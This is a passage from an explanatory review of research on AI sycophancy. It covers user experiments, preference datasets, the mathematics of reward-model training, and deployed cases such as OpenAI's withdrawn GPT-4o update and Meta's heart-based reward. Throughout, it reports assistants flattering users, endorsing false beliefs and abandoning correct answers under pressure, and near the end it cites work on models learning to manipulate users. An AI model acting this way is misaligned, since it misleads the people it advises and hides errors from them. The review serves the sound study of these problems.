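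When the researchers put the question to the model directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving less, roughly the amount ordinary people thought reasonable. Maier and colleagues interpret this as the model accommodating the user's point of view. Whatever the reason, participants never encountered the strong disagreement the model would have produced on its own. The AI challenged nobody's plan, and human advisors did so in 3% of conversations. The experiment therefore can't show how people treat an advisor who contradicts them, but it does show one way that useful or interesting disagreement disappears before anyone can discount it.

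The AI and human advisors also differed in much more than agreement. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote about 65. The AI was also more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. More than a third of the people with a human advisor didn't believe they were talking to a human.

The correlations within each group are more informative about agreement. Among people who talked to the AI, those who felt it had agreed with them tended to rate its advice a little higher (r = 0.25, or about 6% of the variation in ratings). Ratings were more strongly correlated with how rational the AI seemed (r = 0.63). For both AI and human advisors, people who found the advisor more agreeable were also less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them. This is some evidence against the idea that users are suspicious of agreement and correct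 for it.

More encouragingly for frank assistants, people who said the AI had changed their mind rated its advice higher, with a correlation of 0.31. If having one's mind changed were unpleasant in itself, one would expect lower ratings. Good advice might simply both change minds and earn good ratings, which is still roughly what a developer would hope for.

### Shared reasons and shared conclusions

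Disagreement about what to do is different from disagreement about what matters. If the designer cares most about keeping her client, an assistant could tell her to quote 140 hours because a price she can stick to will protect the relationship. It would share her priority but reach a different conclusion. Another assistant might endorse 100 hours because low prices beat competitors. She would like that conclusion but might not care about the reason.

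Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which AI advisors people prefer. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation for work. For each dilemma, they compared replies from three AI advisors side by side and picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. One advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons drawn from the competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. It would recommend that someone who put friendship above achievement stay at home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself.

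Participants chose this third advisor 40% of the time, the advisor that matched them completely 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their conclusion 29% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence against the idea that people mark down disagreement than it first seems, because two of the three advisors recommended the option that people's values favoured and split its support. Together those two got 60% of the choices. The only advisor that recommended against that option got the other 40%, compared with the 33% expected if people had chosen at random. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it rests on things they care about.

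That option may also not be the user's actual decision, because the researchers inferred it from the questionnaire and never asked people what they would do. A parent who ranks family above success may still want to take the promotion. The "opposing" advisor would then be agreeing with that parent, and in a rather appealing way, by giving a family-minded argument for what they already wanted to do.

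The experiment also does not show that shared reasons attracted people. No advisor opposed the favoured option while arguing from the competing value, so it is unclear whether the third advisor won because of its reasons or its contrary conclusion. When the conclusion was the same, sharing the person's reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%).

The preference also didn't carry over to new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job applicants. When people chose advisors for these, the third advisor went from 8 percentage points ahead of the fully matching one to 6 points behind, and no advisor had a clear lead. People also refused all three advisors more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of cases when they would consult it to 38% when it would act for them. Perhaps people enjoy a challenge while the decision is still theirs but want agreement from something that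 will act in their name. However, they also chose advisors for the new tasks without seeing any replies, so the change may have nothing to do with control. All the tasks were hypothetical, and the study didn't measure whether any reply changed a decision.

### The results side by side

| Study | Comparison | Approval | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first assistant against default | 0.5 to 0.8 points lower out of 5 | Opinions changed as often, less often away from neutral; emails equally good |
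| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic assistants against default | No detectable difference | No detectable difference in how often opinions changed or in the emails |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement against disapproval | Quality 0.5 to 0.9 points higher out of 7 | People felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the conflict |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default assistant against no chat | No comparison possible | Opposite-leaning users 0.22 standard deviations closer; better accuracy |
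| Conlon and Schwardmann | Added sycophancy against default | Usefulness 0.07 points lower out of 5 | Most of that convergence disappeared |
| Maier and colleagues | AI advisor against human advisor | About 0.9 standard deviations higher | No detectable difference in donations |
| Park and colleagues | Shared values with opposite conclusion, against two advisors with the favoured conclusion | Chosen 40% of the time, against 31% and 29% | No measure of changed decisions |

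The size of a difference in ratings is a poor guide to how much decisions will differ. One assistant was rated 0.07 points less useful but had lost nearly all of its ability to bring together people with opposite leanings. An advisor rated 0.9 standard deviations higher did not change donations. A developer who saw only the approval ratings would have little idea which of these assistants had changed what people did.

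### Whether approval peaks near today's assistants

People gave lower ratings to the accuracy-first assistant and the disapproving one, which suggests that they like agreement, but they didn't give higher ratings to assistants that agreed more than the default does. Both results could hold if approval rises with agreeableness up to about the level of current assistants and then stops rising.

Naveed and Fain provide the only experiment that compares the default with both less and more sycophantic versions, and the results have the expected shape. Satisfaction was 0.64 points lower for the accuracy-first version than for the default. Subtracting their estimates puts the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions about 0.17 and 0.12 points below the default, differences that could easily be chance. But the test of the more sycophantic versions is rather weak, because each version had only about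 50 users and the default's average of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for higher scores.

The sycophantic versions may not have seemed very different from the default. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the default version gave more positive feedback in 95% of the cases where there was any difference, slightly more often than the sycophantic versions did. The versions differed most in how quickly they abandoned correct answers, and people discussing a four-day week had little chance to notice that.

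The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann doesn't have these weaknesses. It covered about 10,000 chats, the average usefulness rating was 3.52 out of 5, and the added sycophancy was large enough to change people's decisions. If users had wanted more flattery than the default offers, the experiment should have detected it. The default was also fairly typical. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, all of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations. About three quarters were less slanted than the default, and none was as slanted as the more sycophantic version. So there is good support for the claim that raising sycophancy above current levels gains nothing, at least for decisions about money, forecasts and small acts of generosity.

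The claim about going below today's level of agreement is harder to assess. Cheng and colleagues matched their agreeing assistant's rate of endorsement to that of commercial ones, so their live chats compare roughly today's level with outright disapproval. Participants rated the disapproving assistant's quality lower, by about 8% of the length of the scale. That fits the claim, but the step down is very large, and the result doesn't show how people would rate an assistant slightly franker than today's. The accuracy-first assistant was a smaller step in content, judging by its instructions to stay respectful and to disagree only where appropriate, yet its deficit in satisfaction was 16% of the scale. The scales and subjects differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the accuracy-first assistant's manner may explain a good part of its low ratings.

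A further experiment gives partial support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They weren't more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so their approval seems to have been more about the conversation than the advice.

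Whether this result supports a peak depends on how agreeable the three systems were compared with an ordinary assistant, and the experiment can't settle that because it didn't include one. The neutral system is not a substitute, since the researchers designed it to be impartial and ordinary assistants aren't. If the sycophantic system was about as agreeable as today's default, the result is further evidence that assistants less agreeable than the default lose users. If it was much more agreeable, people were choosing more agreement than they normally get, which makes a peak doubtful.

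The other two studies don't help much. Maier and colleagues didn't vary how agreeable the AI was. Park and colleagues found that people chose a contrary conclusion more often than the idea of a peak would suggest, even allowing for the split vote. If that result holds when people state their own decision first, the penalty for disagreeing would depend heavily on how an assistant argues. The designer might then rate "quote 140, because you want to keep this client" as highly as being told 100 was fine.

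No experiment has yet varied an assistant's agreement in small steps while keeping its tone, length and accuracy the same, so the peak remains a reasonable interpretation of scattered data points. It is also unclear why the peak would fall at assistants' current level of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level users like. Alternatively, users may like whatever they have become used to. A franker assistant would get lower ratings for as long as users' tastes stayed the same in the first case, but only until users got used to it in the second.

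## What preference data and reward models do with agreement

Any tendency to rate frank assistants lower can affect training only if it also appears in the comparisons that developers train on. Several large sets of these comparisons are public, so researchers have been able to check.

### What raters choose

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the reply matched the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the others stayed the same.

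Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthful replies also had an advantage. No feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement could turn an even split into about 56–44 at most.

Sharma and colleagues also scored replies to 266 misconceptions with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. A bare correction scored lower than a persuasive endorsement of the misconception 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, although it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers made the comparison deliberately tough by picking each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of correction suggests that "no, 140 hours" and "no, you've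 left out testing and revisions" could get very different scores.

Crowdworkers tended to prefer the explained corrections to the endorsements, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They had no internet access and weren't the people who supposedly held the misconception, so their mistakes are more likely to come from difficulty telling which reply was right than from annoyance at being contradicted.

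Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for less explicit kinds of agreement. In 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies were also more likely to avoid clear guidance (58% against 54%). In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the gaps were one percentage point for validation and six for avoiding clear guidance. In both samples, preferred and rejected replies showed no detectable difference in how often they accepted the user's premise. The gaps are small, and the comparison doesn't show how often the validation was deserved.

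Preferences also vary between datasets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven of them without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a small neural network to find typical differences between paired replies, then tested which differences predicted people's choices. Reddit users favoured replies that took a critical stance and emphasised harms. Annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, disfavoured such replies. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose optimistic replies that left out criticism. PRISM annotators marked down replies that asserted definite opinions, but they marked down refusals to give an opinion on controversial topics even more.

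A developer who combines these datasets may therefore be training a model on contradictory preferences about criticism. But a critical reply may agree with a user who dislikes the same thing. The researchers also analysed the replies without the prompts and left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about useful disagreement on matters of fact.

### Whether the user was right

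Raters who prefer agreement may be recognising that the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated this from a preference for agreement itself by using a language model to judge the validity of users' claims and to score replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority view of human reviewers 92% of the time.

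The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between replies from two models.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
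| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters slightly favoured agreement, and the two replies they compared were most often equally agreeable. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. So only some raters seem to mark down useful disagreement.

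The raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. The effect of the stakes was less consistent. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Preference data can teach a model to agree too readily even when the agreement in the data is deserved. If most designers who ask about an estimate have got it about right, raters will usually be correct to prefer the reply that endorses it. A reward model that can't check estimates may then learn that endorsing them is good, and it would also give a high score to the reply that endorses the designer's mistaken estimate of 100 hours. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether users' claims are valid and rebalancing the data before training.

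### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out that when agreeing replies are over-represented among high-reward replies, training against the reward model makes an assistant more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

For a given prompt, let A be 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the reply's reward. The strength of optimization is β, which is 1/τ in terms of the penalty τ for drifting from the starting model. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is

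change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's replies. The covariance, also taken over those replies, is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger multipliers than correcting ones. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the same formula becomes

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing replies and m₀ is the average for correcting ones.

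Suppose an assistant endorses the designer's 100 hours 30% of the time and corrects her the other 70%. If 60% of raters prefer the endorsement, its reward is again 0.41 higher than the correction's. With the correction's reward set at 0 and β at 1, the multipliers are 1.5 for the endorsement and 1 for the correction, and Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The agreement rate rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, to 39%.

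| Strength of optimization (β) | Agreement rate if 60% of raters prefer the endorsement | Agreement rate if 60% prefer the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

The same process can therefore make an assistant much more or much less sycophantic. The effect also depends on the starting rate. If the assistant had endorsed the estimate only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise that to just 1.5%. If it had never endorsed the estimate, the rate would stay at zero.

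When optimization is weak, whether the agreement rate rises or falls depends on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. The rate changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × the gap. With β at 0.1, the designer's assistant would agree about 0.9 percentage points more often.

Strong optimization can move agreement in the opposite direction from weak optimization because it gives extra weight to the very highest rewards. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, nine in ten endorsements have a reward of −0.2, and the tenth has a reward of 1.5. The average endorsement scores −0.03, so very weak optimization slightly reduces agreement. But with β at 1, the average multiplier is about 1.19 for endorsements and 1 for corrections, so agreement increases, even though a developer who checked only average rewards would expect it to fall.

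### From rater bias to reward

The mean reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, then average across pairs. If the reward model's formula fits people's choices exactly, this average is positive whenever the reward gap is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still guaranteed to be positive if the rater bias is larger than the error.

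A reward model can give corrections a higher average reward than an endorsement that usually beats them, because the size of each margin matters too. Suppose an endorsement beats each of nine ordinary corrections 55% of the time, but loses to one excellent correction 95% of the time. In log-odds, each narrow win adds 0.20 to the endorsement's total and the heavy loss subtracts 2.94, so its average margin is −0.11. The corrections therefore get the higher average reward, provided the excellent one appears in the comparisons.

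This bias favors whatever the user has said, whichever side of an issue they take. Even if a developer included equal numbers of users who overestimate and underestimate their hours, raters might still teach the model to agree with both.

### Which replies reward models score higher

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

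Corrections therefore scored higher than agreement on most prompts. This is evidence against the idea that reward models always favour agreement, but training could still push an assistant towards a user's mistake on many other prompts. The researchers also instructed a model to write equal numbers of both kinds of reply, so the scores may differ from those of replies an assistant would write without such instructions.

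A positive gap doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model is deferring to the user, because the model may be unable to identify the right answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for deference more directly by measuring how often five public reward models switched away from a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from 12% to 87% across models and question sets. Attempts to remove the bias from inside the reward models had mixed results, with the rate falling from 36.5% to 16% in one case and rising from 75.6% to 88.7% in another.

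Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the reward gaps predicted behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less common where correction did. This supports the mechanism, although best-of-N selection only chooses among a model's replies and doesn't retrain it.

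They also found that a model was more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before, over the whole set of prompts taken together. This can happen even if correction earns a higher reward than agreement on most prompts, because the formula gives more weight to prompts where the reward gap is large and the starting model is about equally likely to agree or correct.

The dependence on the starting model may also explain some of the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2's reward model. In one of their tests, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked the assistant about it. Best-of-N selection made an earlier model less likely to repeat the mistake, while reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat it.

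Sharma and colleagues also showed how much a better reward model could help. They told a model to endorse misconceptions, then used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, that would have fallen to about 25%, so a truthful reply was often available when the reward model selected a sycophantic one.

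### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the example with two replies, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the endorsement's advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all the models that agree no more often than the starting one, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The aim is to remove the extra sycophancy while changing as little else as possible.

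The penalty prevents agreement from increasing but doesn't reduce existing agreement, so the designer's assistant would still endorse her 100 hours 30% of the time. A developer who wanted a lower rate would need a larger penalty.

It is also hard to know when to apply the penalty. The developer needs a detector for replies that agree with the user, but the user's view may only be implied. "A hundred hours is a sensible starting point" could be politeness or an endorsement. Because training rewards replies that escape the penalty, the assistant may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

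The formula also applies only when the user is wrong, so someone has to know that 100 hours is too few. If the developer penalised all agreement instead, the assistant would lose reward for correctly telling a designer that their estimate was good.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test the benefit of their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, which shows that the general approach can work. It is still unclear whether the smallest possible penalty preserves more of an assistant's other good qualities than a cruder one.

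### Users and independent raters

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If the cause is a shared mistake, the bias should be strongest when users rate replies to their own prompts, since they are judging corrections of their own mistakes. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgements.

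This is plausible for the designer, who judges replies partly by her own estimate. Another designer who has just underestimated a similar job might prefer the correction. But an independent rater who knows nothing about web projects may be no better at spotting the mistake. The crowdworkers who judged replies to misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study were independent, and they still sometimes chose the sycophantic reply.

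The public datasets are inconclusive. Chatbot Arena voters rate replies to their own prompts, and their strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But Movva and colleagues report that Community Alignment's annotators were also told to start their own conversations, and those annotators slightly preferred less agreement with such claims. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the instructions to raters and how the replies were produced. A fair test would randomly assign the same pairs of replies to the user who wrote the prompt or to somebody else.

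Using AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the choices of Google's Gemma, which judged replies using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the model scored named behaviours separately, the researchers could see the problem and forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours.

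Well-meant instructions to an AI judge can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising rather than suppressing these values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so the problem depends on which values the developer asks the judge to reward.

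### Where in training sycophancy appears

Biased preference data can't fully explain sycophancy if models are already sycophantic before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, comparing base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions from later stages. The first of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training usually follows.

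The researchers found two behaviours with different origins. One was deference to a claim in the prompt. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities towards B. Every base model moved towards the claimed answer, and they generally gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order.

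Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of that movement wasn't deference.

Counting changed answers can make later training look more protective than it is. A model changes its answer only if the claim shifts the log-odds by more than the model's initial lead for that answer. For example, a shift of 2 will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Later training increased these leads by a factor of about two to twenty, so models often kept their answers even though the claims still shifted the log-odds as much.

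The other behaviour, giving up an answer when the user objected, mostly appeared after the base stage. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested usually kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The objection contained no argument or alternative answer, so it was weak evidence that the model was wrong.

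The tendency to give way to objections was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Tülu 3 models gave way most at that stage, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage. These results come from multiple-choice questions, mostly with small models and only one objection per conversation, so they may not hold for large assistants in long discussions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using three established tests on three open model families. The table shows the results averaged across the families.

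| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy in advice (ELEPHANT) | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, and by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The largest increase in agreement with users' opinions after preference training came in one model during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

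The high rate at which base models gave way in Yang and colleagues' test seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' result, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues escalated the user's objections to include arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Base models may give way to something that looks like evidence without having learned to give way whenever a user objects.

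Both studies weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. The modest changes at that stage also make sense if reward models favour correction on most prompts. But the findings don't rule out a role for human feedback. Yang and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that preferred replies were more strongly associated with sycophancy than rejected ones in all three model families. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to matter more partly because it used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

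Human preferences may also have indirectly influenced the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. Much of its data came from larger AI models that had been through preference training, so the new models may have learned to agree by imitating them. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because the larger models' training data is not public.

Human feedback that only weakly favors useful disagreement can also leave an assistant sycophantic, even if the sycophancy came from somewhere else. Sharma and colleagues point out that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. In the designer's example, the assistant starts out endorsing her estimate 30% of the time. Fairly strong training reduces this to 5% if 60% of raters prefer the correction, but leaves it at 30% if raters are evenly split.

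## Ratings and user behaviour as training signals in deployed assistants

Developers can train an assistant on its users' reactions as well as on annotators' comparisons. These reactions include ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion. When the designer only partly follows a correction, that can affect training only if the developer records what she does or how things turn out for her.

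### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

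The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

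This can happen without any change in what users like. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting the designer 0.30 higher than endorsing her 100 hours, while a signal based on thumbs ratings scores the endorsement 0.41 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.23. If each signal has half the weight, the endorsement leads by 0.055. Strong optimisation can turn a lead that small into a large change in behaviour.

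OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company described its explanation as an early assessment.

The account is clearer about the warnings that OpenAI missed. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The results of the existing tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust those results over the testers' impressions.

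Users' approval therefore counted twice, once as a reward in training and again as evidence for releasing the model. A trial that relies on thumbs-up rates and users' preferences is unlikely to reveal that training has made a model too eager to please, because the same bias raises the model's score in both training and the trial. An agreeable model can gain twice in this way even if everyone follows every correction. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI measured whether people acted on the model's advice.

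OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help if people eventually find out which advice was bad.

### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

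Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might leave people with less control over their own lives. They looked for the risk, which they call disempowerment potential, that Claude might distort someone's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. A language model classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

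Severe risks were rare in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by sycophantically validating what they already thought, and only rarely by making things up.

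The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A smaller number of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Among these, ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made judgements against their own values. Those users often expressed regret, for instance about sending a message that Claude had written for them. Users with false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so they had no reason to complain.

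High ratings for risky conversations don't prove that users preferred harmful advice. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one may be right to rate it highly, even though they handed over a personal decision. The researchers also had no ratings of what Claude could have said instead, so they couldn't measure whether disagreement lowered ratings. Many of these people followed Claude's agreeable advice too closely, which is a different problem from the designer's failure to act enough on a correction.

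Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and for each prompt they selected the reply the model scored highest from up to 32. This didn't reduce disempowering replies, but it didn't increase them much. Raw thumbs ratings may therefore be a riskier signal than this kind of preference model, which fits OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o, though this model wouldn't have corrected the problem either.

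Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments that trained models on feedback from simulated users, and concludes that if even a very small fraction of users reward manipulation, a model may learn to manipulate those users in particular. A trial that reports only average satisfaction could easily miss such manipulation.

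### Hearts, goodbyes and longer conversations

An experiment published by Meta isolates the effect of training on user reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to the predictions, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

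| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye too often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The most strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still talking. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the assistant agreed more with people who were wrong, but a reward that barely depends on accuracy does little to prevent that.

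*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a later Meta project that produced 15 versions of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers built one model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and another to predict a thumbs-up, but decided that neither was safe to use as a direct training reward. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and pleasantries are common, and rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer. The developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

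They had already seen too much optimisation reduce engagement. Their reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor on about 71% of prompts from user traffic, yet active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

Continuing a conversation is a form of user behaviour, but it is different from acting on the advice. If the designer reads "you've left out testing and revisions", closes the chat and rewrites her quote, she has used the advice well, but a reward for longer conversations would count the exchange as a failure.

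### Training on whether people accept suggestions

Code assistants come closer to training on uptake. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

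0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training on real users' choices, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from interrupting people less.

With this kind of reward, people's reluctance to follow a correction directly affects training. When the AI advised on every decision in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-rated experts accepted contrary advice 38% of the time and other people 73%. Under Cursor's simplified rule, correcting an expert would earn an average of 0.13 and correcting anyone else would earn 0.48. If people accepted agreement 95% of the time (an invented figure), agreeing would earn 0.70, so the assistant would learn to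 agree with both groups. If agreeing weren't an option and the acceptance threshold were 50%, it would correct the other people and say nothing to the experts. The designer would then never see the correction, so she couldn't benefit from it.

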